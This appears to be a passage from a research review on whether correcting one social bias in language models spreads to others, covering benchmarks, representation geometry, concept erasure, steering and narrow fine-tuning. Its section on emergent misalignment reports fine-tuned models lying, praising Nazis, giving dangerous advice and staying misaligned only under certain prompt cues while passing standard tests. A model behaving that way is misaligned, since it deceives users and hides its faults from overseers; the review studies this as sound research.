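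In Chand et al.'s experiment, fewer than half of the interventions lowered the stereotype score on the target attribute. A chart compares each intervention's effect on the target with its side effects, but the count of 151 deteriorations includes both interventions that lowered the target score and those that didn't. Xu et al. and Raj et al. both include gender, the trained attribute, in their charts, so readers can at least compare it with the untrained attributes.

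The second control is a copy of the model that receives the same amount of training on unrelated material. Any training can change a model's answers, so the effect of gender training is the change beyond what the unrelated training causes. Suppose accuracy on ambiguous questions about appearance falls by 14 points after gender training and by 12 points after training on the same number of similar questions about fruit. Then only 2 points of the drop are due to the gender content. For methods that remove a direction from a model's activations, the equivalent control is to remove a random direction. For prompts, it is a neutral instruction of the same length.

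None of these four studies includes such a control. Raj and colleagues add 100 general instructions to every training set but don't train a copy on general instructions alone. Like Xu and colleagues, they also repeat their experiments with other attributes in place of gender. These repeats can show whether gender examples have a special effect, but they can't separate the effects of debiasing from those of training in general, because every version involves debiasing.

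The experiments on cars and toxic comments described earlier are better designed in this respect. In both, the researchers compared a corrected classifier with one trained on the same data without the correction, and the targeted bias fell. This is one reason the evidence that bias moves elsewhere is firmer for image classifiers than for language models, and why the toxicity results are good evidence that a correction can spread.

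An older experiment shows how much ordinary training can change bias scores. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) tested two small models, BERT and GPT-2, on the gender questions in CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 is neutral. They applied two debiasing methods: swapping gendered words in the training text and randomly switching off parts of the network during training (dropout). They also trained the original models, without any debiasing, to detect toxic comments using two datasets, Jigsaw and RtGender.

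| Model | Original | Word swapping | Dropout | Jigsaw, no debiasing | RtGender, no debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.25 | 55.34 | 55.73 | 51.91 | 56.11 |
| GPT-2 | 56.87 | 54.96 | 57.63 | 47.71 | 46.18 |

In three of the four cases, training to detect toxic comments changed the score more than either debiasing method did. Word swapping lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 1.91 points, a net change of only five of the 262 gender pairs. The toxicity training isn't a perfect control, because Jigsaw contains offensive comments about gender and RtGender labels posts by their author's gender. But it wasn't meant to reduce bias, and a researcher who had tested only the debiased models could easily have credited debiasing with a change that ordinary training also produces.

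### Do the benchmarks measure bias?

Both controls work only if the test measures bias. Chand and colleagues acknowledge two criticisms of StereoSet. Blodgett and colleagues argued in 2021 that such benchmarks reflect the norms and stereotypes of a particular time and place, in this case the modern English-speaking world. Govil and colleagues later questioned StereoSet's spelling and grammar, and whether all of its stereotypes reflect harmful biases.

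In StereoSet's example about a Hispanic neighbour, the anti-stereotyped continuation is twice as long as the stereotyped one and is about education instead of language, so a model may prefer one of them for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. If that preference stays constant, it doesn't distort a comparison of scores before and after training. But if training against gender bias makes a model favour short answers, its score on race could change even if its bias about Hispanic people hasn't.

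BBQ has a different weakness. "Unknown" is always the correct answer to its ambiguous questions, so a model can do well by learning that pattern. Raj and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether their models process social information differently or have become better at producing "benchmark-shaped output". This risk is greatest in Paraschou and colleagues' study, because they trained and tested on the same benchmark.

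Different measures also often disagree. Jeoung and Diesner compared CrowS-Pairs with the Sentence Encoder Association Test, which measures how closely a model associates male and female names or words with subjects such as careers, science and the arts. An effect size of zero means no difference. After word swapping, GPT-2 looked slightly less biased on CrowS-Pairs, but its effect size grew on five of the six association tests, and on two of those it rose from almost zero to about 0.9. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that this happened because word swapping dealt with pronouns, whereas the association test relies on names.

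Newer models show the same problem. Xu and colleagues tested their trained models on BBQ and on FairMT-Bench, which has five-turn conversations with open-ended answers. In 9 of 22 combinations of model and training method, one score rose while the other fell, although some of the changes were very small.

Raj and colleagues compared many debiasing methods on five benchmarks. The table shows how many points Llama 3.1 8B was from neutral before debiasing and after each of two existing methods.

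| Test | Original model | Self-debiasing prompt | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 15.2 | 3.3 | 13.2 |
| StereoSet | 8.3 | 4.8 | 34.5 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 7.4 | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 3.0 | 5.0 | 35.5 |
| WinoBias | 27.7 | 16.9 | 27.8 |
| WinoGender | 19.2 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

A researcher who used only ambiguous BBQ questions would conclude that DPO had almost eliminated bias and that the prompt had made it worse, while one who used only StereoSet would conclude the opposite. WinoBias and WinoGender test for the same kind of gender bias, yet the prompt improved one score by almost 11 points and slightly worsened the other. If two tests of gender bias can give such different results for the same model, then a drop in gender bias on one test and a rise in religious bias on another may reflect differences between the tests rather than bias moving from gender to religion.

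## Whether a model stores gender, race and religion separately

Researchers can also study spillover by looking inside the model. An edit to its representation of gender or religion should not affect the other if the two are separate. If they overlap, the edit will change both, and researchers can use simple geometry to predict by how much.

### Finding the direction for an attribute

Chand and colleagues found their gender direction by comparing phrases such as "He is" and "She is", a method they adapted from work on word embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences didn't all point the same way, partly because each pair carries its own associations, so they used principal component analysis (PCA)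 to find the line that captures the most variation.

This step is easy to get wrong because standard PCA begins by subtracting the average difference, which can remove the attribute being sought. Suppose two pairs give the differences (10, 1) and (10, −1). The first coordinate, which is the same in both, is evidently gender. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA returns the second coordinate and misses gender completely. Researchers can avoid this by skipping the subtraction or by comparing the average vectors of the two groups, as Karvonen and Marks did in their hiring experiments. The description by Chand and colleagues fits PCA with or without the subtraction. If they used the standard kind, their directions may have captured little of each attribute, which would help explain why logit steering so often failed to reduce the target bias.

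### What removing one direction does to another

Let $u$ be the gender direction and $w$ the religion direction, both of length 1, and let $c = u \cdot w$ be the cosine of the angle between them. The model's reading on an attribute is how far its activation $h$ extends along that direction, so $h \cdot u$ is the gender reading. Removing the gender direction turns $h$ into $h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$, as before, so the religion reading becomes

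$$h' \cdot w = h \cdot w - c\,(h \cdot u)$$

A text about a soldier that mentions neither gender nor religion should ideally have a reading of zero for both. If its gender reading is 2, which leans male, and the overlap $c$ between the two directions is 0.3, removing gender lowers the religion reading by 0.6. A religion reading of 0.5, which leans Christian, becomes −0.1, which is almost neutral. A reading of −0.5, which leans Muslim, becomes −1.1, more than twice as far from neutral. Removing gender can therefore shrink or enlarge the religious bias. If the directions are at right angles, $c$ is zero and the religion reading doesn't change.

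The size of the side effect also depends on how researchers remove the direction. Karvonen and Marks found that setting readings to zero left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, so they moved each reading to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about men average 5 and texts about women average 3, the midpoint is 4. A text with a reading of 5 then moves by 1, compared with 5 if the reading were set to zero, and with $c = 0.3$ the change in its religion reading shrinks from 1.5 to 0.3.

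### Where the linear picture stops holding

Representing each attribute as a single direction is a simplification. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) used one direction for gender in word embeddings but two for religion. The directions also depended on the choice of words. For nationality, the main direction from the full word list had a cosine similarity of only 0.56 with the one from a list of eight words. For religion, the similarity was 0.72.

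Directions vary with context too. *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that handle both text and images. In one of them, Janus-Pro 7B, the step from "female CEO" to "male CEO" pointed in a different direction from the step from "female nurse" to "male nurse". Across gender, race and age, such steps were about 30 degrees off their attribute's average direction. Removing the average direction from such a step leaves half its length (sin 30° = 0.5), so the model could still distinguish male from female CEOs. Directions aren't completely tied to context, though. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), a race vector learned on one prediction task reduced racial bias on another in most settings.

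The formula also describes only the layer where researchers make the edit. Later layers transform the vectors nonlinearly, and they may not use a reading or may recover the attribute from other information. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, had Mistral 7B predict how Americans of different ages, races, religions and parties answer survey questions. In some parts of the model, the distances between groups matched real differences of opinion fairly well, with correlations of up to 0.63. Yet replacing a person's entire demographic identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error. If the model barely uses two directions, an overlap between them would have little effect on its answers.

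### Erasing an attribute completely

Concept-erasure methods try to remove all information about an attribute from a model's vectors. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the projection described above. Researchers train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, remove the direction it relies on, and train another on what is left, continuing until the classifiers do no better than chance. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) showed that removing one well-chosen direction can achieve the same result. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with a formula that makes the average vectors for men and women identical. After this edit, linear classifiers using BERT's vectors for short biographies predicted the subjects' gender no better than chance.

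Removing fewer directions reduces the potential overlap with other attributes, but it also leaves gender information behind. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, nonlinear classifiers still identified gender with more than 90% accuracy after the edit. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) measured the information remaining in 13 language models, averaging over gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A small neural network still beat guessing by 19.1 points after LEACE and by 15.2 after INLP. The paper's own method, which edits vectors only along directions in which the vectors of ordinary texts vary, cut these figures to 1.5 and 1.8 points. More thorough erasure can also destroy other information. According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), it often requires removing a large subspace, which can make the remaining vectors less useful.

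Avitan and colleagues also tested their method on photographs of celebrities labelled for 40 characteristics. They erased one characteristic at a time and checked whether classifiers could still recognise five others, either those most correlated with it or those least correlated. For "male", the five most correlated included lipstick, heavy makeup and having no beard. One test allowed average accuracy on the five to fall by at most one point. Under that limit, the strongest version of the method succeeded for 39 of the 40 characteristics with the least correlated five, but for only 19 with the most correlated. With a limit of three points, the figures were 40 and 34.

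Correlation in the data thus predicts damage much more clearly here than it did for classifiers that make decisions about people, perhaps partly because the correlations here are far stronger. The correlation between "male" and lipstick is about 0.80 in size, while those in the data used by Chen and colleagues never exceeded 0.101.

But Avitan and colleagues measured whether a characteristic remained readable, not whether a model treated people differently because of it, so damage in this sense is not the same as bias. If erasing gender made race harder to read, a model that screens applicants might become fairer on race, while one that has to recognise racial slurs might get worse at doing so.

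### How much the directions overlap

Lu and Rimsky (2024), in *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, directly measured how much the representations of gender, race and religion bias overlap in a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. For each bias, they subtracted the model's activations for anti-stereotyped answers from those for stereotyped ones and averaged the differences to get a vector. The gender and race vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Two random vectors of the same size (4,096 dimensions) typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016.

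In the base model, which had not been tuned for chat, the cosine was much lower and tended to fall in later layers. The other two pairs of attributes showed the same pattern. Lu and Rimsky suggest that training on human feedback may have taught the model to treat different kinds of prejudice as one category of things to refuse.

Their vectors run from anti-stereotyped to stereotyped answers, whereas the gender direction of Chand and colleagues runs from "She is" to "He is". A cosine of 0.8 therefore means that the chat model represents sexist and racist answers similarly, but it could still store gender and race separately, with its he–she direction almost at right angles to its direction for race.

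When each attribute occupies several directions, a single cosine isn't enough to compare two attributes. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), which compares model behaviours rather than social attributes, averages the squared cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces. The score is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. For two single directions with cosine $c$, the score is $c^2$, so a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.09 and 0.8 gives 0.64.

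Lin and colleagues looked for overlap by removing what the attributes have in common. They kept each attribute's average direction, which they regard as legitimate knowledge of what distinguishes the groups, and treated deviations from it in particular contexts as bias. They then combined the deviations for gender, race and age, extracted a few shared directions, and removed those from the model. They tested the result on socioeconomic status, which they had not used to find the directions. For text, they measured how much the model's responses differ in meaning when only the person's group changes, with 0 meaning no difference. This difference fell from 0.35 to 0.32 in Janus and from 0.32 to 0.29 in a second model, BAGEL.

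These improvements are consistent with a shared component but don't prove there is one. In Janus, two debiasing prompts designed for the other attributes reduced the difference for socioeconomic status just as much, to 0.31 and 0.32. Two descriptions can also differ in meaning without either being prejudiced.

Lin and colleagues argue that when a method uses a separate direction for each attribute, the directions interfere with one another. One such method, FairImagen, improved BAGEL's image descriptions on gender (from 0.31 to 0.27, where 0 is ideal) and age (from 0.47 to 0.41) but made them worse on race (from 0.25 to 0.34). In Janus, however, the same method improved all three, so separate directions don't inevitably interfere.

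### Steering features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. The features came from dictionary learning, which breaks a model's activations down into millions of features without anyone specifying which attributes to find. Each feature is a direction that becomes active on a recognisable topic. Researchers can add a multiple of a feature to the activations and see how the model's answers change.

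Steering has a simpler side effect than projection. Adding an amount $s$ along $u$ changes the reading along $w$ by the same amount, $s\,c$, in every text. With $s = 2$ and $c = 0.3$, a reading of 0.5 becomes 1.1 and a reading of −0.5 becomes 0.1.

One feature, labelled "gender bias awareness", was active in discussions of gender bias. Moving it from its lowest to its highest useful setting raised the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Anthropic describes the change in age bias as an off-target effect. This is evidence of overlap between the two biases, but both changed in the same direction, so a developer who turned the feature down might reduce both. The comparison covers only the two extreme settings, so it doesn't show whether either produces less bias than the unmodified model.

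Political features also had unexpected effects. One labelled as opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration itself increased them by only 3.9%. The labels come from the texts in which a feature is active, and those texts evidently don't determine how the feature affects the model's answers.

Two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower bias on all nine BBQ attributes. Turning up the second reduced the bias score by 17% for age and 7% for disability, with no loss of accuracy. The neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy, which could mean that the model answered "unknown" too often. Anthropic drew only ten samples per question, so the smaller changes are uncertain. In preliminary tests on political questions, ordinary prompts had off-target effects comparable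 to those of steering.

### Neurons that recognise bias

Chand and colleagues expected overlap between attributes to make side effects inevitable and often harmful, but *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where overlap helped. Its method, KnowBias, strengthens the parts of a model that recognise prejudice instead of suppressing the parts that produce it.

The researchers began with simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills (no) and whether believing that it does is a form of racial bias (yes). The questions name an attribute but never a particular group. For each neuron, the researchers estimated how much its activation contributed to the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly on enough questions, then multiplied those neurons' activations by a constant whenever the model ran.

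To test whether the effect carried over, they used questions about one attribute to find neurons, then measured bias on gender, race and religion. The table shows Llama 3.2 3B's combined ICAT score on StereoSet, where 100 is ideal.

| Neurons found with questions about | Tested on gender | Tested on race | Tested on religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.00 | 74.87 | 61.96 |
| Gender | 84.00 | 78.41 | 68.83 |
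| Race | 85.50 | 82.31 | 67.83 |
| Religion | 83.51 | 78.34 | 68.42 |

All nine scores improved, by an average of 9.3 points on the attribute in the questions and 8.1 on the others, so most of the benefit carried over. The race neurons improved the gender score more than the gender neurons did.

Carryover of this kind doesn't necessarily come from shared knowledge. *CogBias* (2026) reports similar carryover among four families of cognitive bias, where a direction learned for one family also worked on the others. But directions at right angles to the learned ones did about as well, with no significant difference in any of eight comparisons, so the improvement probably came from disturbing the model in general. Pan and colleagues checked for this by amplifying the same number of random neurons, which worked much less well. They also found that combining the neurons for all three attributes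 worked better than using only those the attributes had in common, so the knowledge is only partly shared.

A change that raises a model's ICAT score can also be worse for the people concerned. In one of the paper's examples, the original model gave an 84% probability to a man taking food to a homeless shelter and 11% to him looking for a car to steal. After the researchers amplified neurons they had found using questions about race and problem-solving, each had a probability of about 50%. This balance raises the ICAT score, even though the model had become more than four times as likely to choose the criminal stereotype.

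The cross-attribute table also covers just one small model and one test. In Qwen3 4B, the combined set of neurons raised the gender score on that test from 73.45 to 83.00, but lowered the race score from 74.41 to 72.14 and the religion score from 74.45 to 71.05.

### When overlap helps and when it harms

When biases share structure, reducing one can therefore reduce or worsen another. For projection, the outcome depends on how gender and religion readings correlate across the texts a model processes. Suppose again that the cosine is 0.3. Half the texts have a gender reading of 2 and half have −2, and every religion reading is either 0.5 or −0.5. The table shows the religion reading's average distance from neutral before and after removing the gender direction.

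| Relationship in the texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male-leaning texts lean Christian, female-leaning texts lean Muslim | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Male-leaning texts lean Muslim, female-leaning texts lean Christian | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| No relationship | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In general, let $b$ be the slope of the line through zero that best predicts the religion reading from the gender reading. Removing the gender direction changes the average squared religion reading by

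$$c\,(c - 2b) \times \text{average of } (h \cdot u)^2$$

If $c$ is positive, religious bias falls when $b is more than half of $c$ and grows when it is less. In the three rows, $b$ is 0.25, −0.25 and 0, and half of $c$ is 0.15. A cosine alone therefore indicates how large the side effect could be, but not whether it will be good or bad. The slope can differ between models and sets of texts, which may be one reason the results of Chand and colleagues varied so much between runs.

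The effect on other biases also depends on what the edited direction or neurons represent. A he–she direction distinguishes two groups, and there is no general reason to expect removing it to bring Christians and Muslims closer together in the model. A direction that distinguishes stereotyped from fair answers is more likely to affect several biases in the same way, because stereotyped answers resemble one another inside the model. The know-bias neurons and Anthropic's two balance features seem to be of this general kind, and they produced the broadest improvements.

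Researchers could easily test this explanation. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed separate steering vectors for eight attributes in Mistral 7B, each from 300 pairs of more and less stereotyped answers. They tested each vector only on its own attribute and left interactions between attributes to future work. Researchers could measure the 28 cosines between the vectors, then test every vector on all eight attributes. This would show whether the vectors that overlap most also affect other attributes most.

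## Whether narrow training stays narrow

Training examples about men and women don't cover questions about religion or age, so any spillover to those attributes depends on how the model generalizes. Experiments with other kinds of narrow fine-tuning, including some on computer code, give an idea of how far the effects of such training can spread.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

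The researchers also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither made the model misbehave on unrelated questions. Since the second dataset contained the same insecure answers as the original, the researchers suggested that training on insecure code causes general misbehaviour only when the code implies bad intentions.

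A later experiment makes that control less reassuring. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on the same teaching dataset. The model almost never gave misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the researchers added a sentence about preparing class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. In one example, the model rejected fixed gender roles when asked normally, but said that women belong in the kitchen when asked with the classroom sentence added. Models trained on secure code showed no such effect, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching dataset reached only 0.3%.

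Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data can hide the problem in a similar way. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt told it to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 25.0%. With the same formatting instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. If debiasing works the same way, a model trained on multiple-choice questions about gender could seem unchanged on religion in free conversation but answer multiple-choice questions about religion differently.

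### Why the effect spreads

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned from its original training text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in any of them made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. The researchers then searched 2.1 million features of the model's activations for those that had become more active after fine-tuning. Adding one of these, which they call "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

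*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the features' origins, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If a model associates contempt for women and contempt for Muslims with the same kind of villain, training on one could plausibly affect the other, but neither study tested this.

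The persona account does not explain why training strengthens a whole character when a narrower change would fit the examples just as well. One proposed answer is that the general change is easier to learn. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which adjusting a persona direction reduced the training error faster than learning the narrow behaviour did.

A simple linear model illustrates the idea. Suppose that answers to coding questions depend on a general feature of strength $a$, which is equally active on other questions, and a specific feature of strength $b$, which is active only on coding questions. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each feature's weight in proportion to its strength. The change on other questions, as a share of the change on coding questions, is then

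$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

If the general feature is twice as strong as the specific one, 80% of the change carries over to other questions, compared with 20% if it is half as strong. The model fits its training examples equally well in both cases. A developer could prevent the carry-over by freezing the general feature's weight, or by also training on other questions whose answers should stay the same.

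Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule. No strong run fitted the training data equally well while being better aligned on other questions. One would expect this if the general solution is easier to learn, although a different training method might still find a narrow one.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that a general evil character is involved. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close 822 chat prompts were to the average training prompt in the model's internal space. Closer prompts got worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only −0.07 for the original models, so the closer prompts weren't simply more provocative. The −0.73 overstates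 how well distance predicts individual answers, because they averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

They also found that the internal direction for misalignment depends on the training data. In the open model Olmo 3.1, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%.

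Their last argument is weaker. They reason that if fine-tuning gave a model an evil persona, the model should behave like one prompted to be evil. Across four models, the correlation between distance from the training data and misbehaviour averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning but only −0.08 under an evil prompt. But the models differed widely under the evil prompt. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66, about the same as after fine-tuning.

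Other explanations don't involve a persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one in which fine-tuning makes the model follow instructions more closely and see hostile intent in them. As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the question contested.

### Training on one political topic

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a closer parallel to correcting a single attribute. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on right-leaning answers about one topic at a time and tested them on six topics. Another model labelled each answer as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1), with no neutral option, and the average label was the tested model's stance on the topic.

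The researchers measured spillover from training on topic $j$ as the typical change on the other five topics:

$$R_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(S_i - S_i^0\right)^2}$$

Here $S_i^0$ is the stance on topic $i$ before training and $S_i$ the stance afterwards. If every other topic moved 0.8 points to the right, $R_j$ would be 0.8, which means a net 40 out of 100 answers switched from left to right.

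To find the neurons responsible, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model on every topic and ran both versions on the same text. They scored each neuron by how much its activation differed between the two:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{average over words of } (a_{\text{right}} - a_{\text{left}})^2}$$

The average is over tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. For each topic, they listed the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. They called the neurons on all six lists, about 4.35% of the total, general political neurons, and the rest topic-specific neurons. Copying the general neurons' activations from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers to the right across topics. Copying the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly affected answers on their own topic.

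The researchers then repeated the right-leaning training with the general neurons frozen. Each cell shows the spillover to other topics, first from ordinary training and then with those neurons frozen.

| Topic of training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 → 0.43 | 0.48 → 0.29 | 0.68 → 0.33 | 0.65 → 0.33 |
| Race | 0.52 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.15 | 0.43 → 0.36 | 0.51 → 0.29 |
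| Economy | 0.68 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.28 | 0.63 → 0.27 | 0.64 → 0.38 |
| Immigration | 0.68 → 0.48 | 0.29 → 0.26 | 0.49 → 0.30 | 0.52 → 0.48 |
| Gender | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.38 → 0.28 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Science | 0.55 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.57 → 0.48 |
| Average | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.23 | 0.52 → 0.32 | 0.56 → 0.36 |

Freezing reduced spillover in all 24 cases, by 33% to 40% on average depending on the model. The paper reports reductions of about 20%, which for three of the models matches the drop in points on the stance scale. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come just from training fewer neurons. Training on gender spilled over least in all four models, but it still shifted the models' stances on other topics considerably.

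Some of this spillover probably comes from direct training, because the topics overlap. One sample question from the crime data is whether the justice system treats black people less fairly than white people, so a model trained on that data also learns a position on race.

The evidence for general political neurons is also less clear than it looks in the table. About 87% of the neurons on a typical list appear on all the others. This overlap could mean that political stance is mostly general, or that the score is higher for neurons with large activations on any text. Lengthening the lists also brought back much of the spillover, although the longer lists contain all the neurons on the shorter ones. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on crime and drew the general neurons from the top 25% instead of the top 5%, spillover rose from 0.43 to 0.70. Training can apparently produce the same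 general shift through other neurons.

### From economics to social groups

Political training can also affect how a model talks about social groups. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, one with right-leaning answers and the other with left-leaning answers, all in dry academic prose. On ten other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, the first version moved right and the second moved left by almost the same amount. The shift extended to everyday matters such as holiday plans and food, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved.

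The researchers also asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" The original GPT-4.1 never gave an extreme answer. The version trained on right-leaning economics gave one 28% of the time, and a version trained on the musical tastes of a conservative country music fan gave one 51% of the time.

Training a model on how groups are treated can also shift its politics. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 questions about workplace matters such as hiring and performance reviews, with answers that presented individual complaints as structural problems. The model moved left on other subjects about 90% as far as it did after training on left-leaning economics. A company that trains its chatbot on diversity guidance could therefore change the chatbot's politics by accident.

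These effects were smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Training on right-leaning economics shifted it about a fifth as much as GPT-4.1, and training on left-leaning economics about half as much. Putting five of the training examples in a prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of it on other topics. Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting is an easy way to preview the direction of a side effect, but not its size.

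A change in political answers doesn't always reflect an ideology in the training data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer sports teams from coastal areas and another to prefer Southern teams, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers differed substantially from the original model's, but they usually resembled each other and had no clear lean. A researcher who trained only the Southern version could easily have attributed the change to Southern identity.

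### Training on unequal treatment

The effects look narrower in experiments that trained models directly on unequal treatment. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1,000 acceptable answers about selecting animals by sex, as farmers do for breeding. The models then applied the same reasoning to people. On questions about gender equality, for example in the workplace, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Scores on general tests of misalignment hardly changed.

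The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples, which makes this kind of transfer more likely. In a parallel experiment on privacy, rewording the questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The researchers attribute the transfer to similar internal representations, which agrees with the finding that prompts close to the training data change most. They didn't test race or age, so the experiment shows that sex-based selection can spread from animals to people, but not whether it can lead to selection by other attributes.

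*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a security study, found that prejudice induced against one group stayed mostly with that group. The study checked only other groups within the same attribute, such as other religions, so it doesn't show whether prejudice against a religion also affects how a model treats women.

Bias can spread further when it enters through a model's stored memory instead of its training. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026), researchers put biased material about one attribute into an agent's memory and measured its bias on other attributes. Bias increased in 70.19% of the pairings. The exception was material biased against older people, which often reduced other biases. The researchers attribute this to the material's emphasis on speed and efficiency, which they say made religion and nationality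 less relevant to the agent's decisions.

### Does good behaviour spread as readily as bad?

The effects of training on correct and incorrect advice are difficult to compare because most chat models already behave well on the standard tests. When OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on correct advice, it didn't become misaligned, but it couldn't improve much either, since the original model rarely gives misaligned answers.

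Misaligned models seemed at first to recover quickly. After training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on such recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also appeared to undo the damage almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Dubiński and colleagues found that even after 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o was misaligned 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled the code training.

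Good behaviour learned earlier doesn't necessarily survive narrow fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose original training included extra text about well-behaved AI were less misaligned at first than models trained without it, but both groups became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

Social bias is a better test because models have more room to improve. Paraschou and colleagues and Raj and colleagues both found that training against gender bias improved overall results on other attributes. Lan and colleagues corrected small models only for gender and race, and report improvements on religion, nationality, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. So fairness can spread too, but these studies don't show whether it spreads as far as prejudice would. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on fair examples about a group and another copy on matched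 prejudiced examples about the same group, then test both on other groups.

### What governs how far the effect spreads

Adding ordinary conversations to the training data often reduces the spread. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat and half was bad advice, and only one of six models became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Graham and colleagues also mixed in an equal amount of ordinary data. Their left-leaning version kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original on all ten subjects, while the right-leaning version differed on only two. But the coding experiments showed that a model trained on such a mix may pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad examples.

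The content of the added examples can matter more than their number. In the privacy experiment by Bakman and colleagues, examples from the affected area reliably reduced the problem, but general safety data did not, even at four times the size of the original training data. If debiasing works the same way, which is still conjecture, general chat data would do little to keep gender training from harming answers about physical appearance, while examples about appearance would help.

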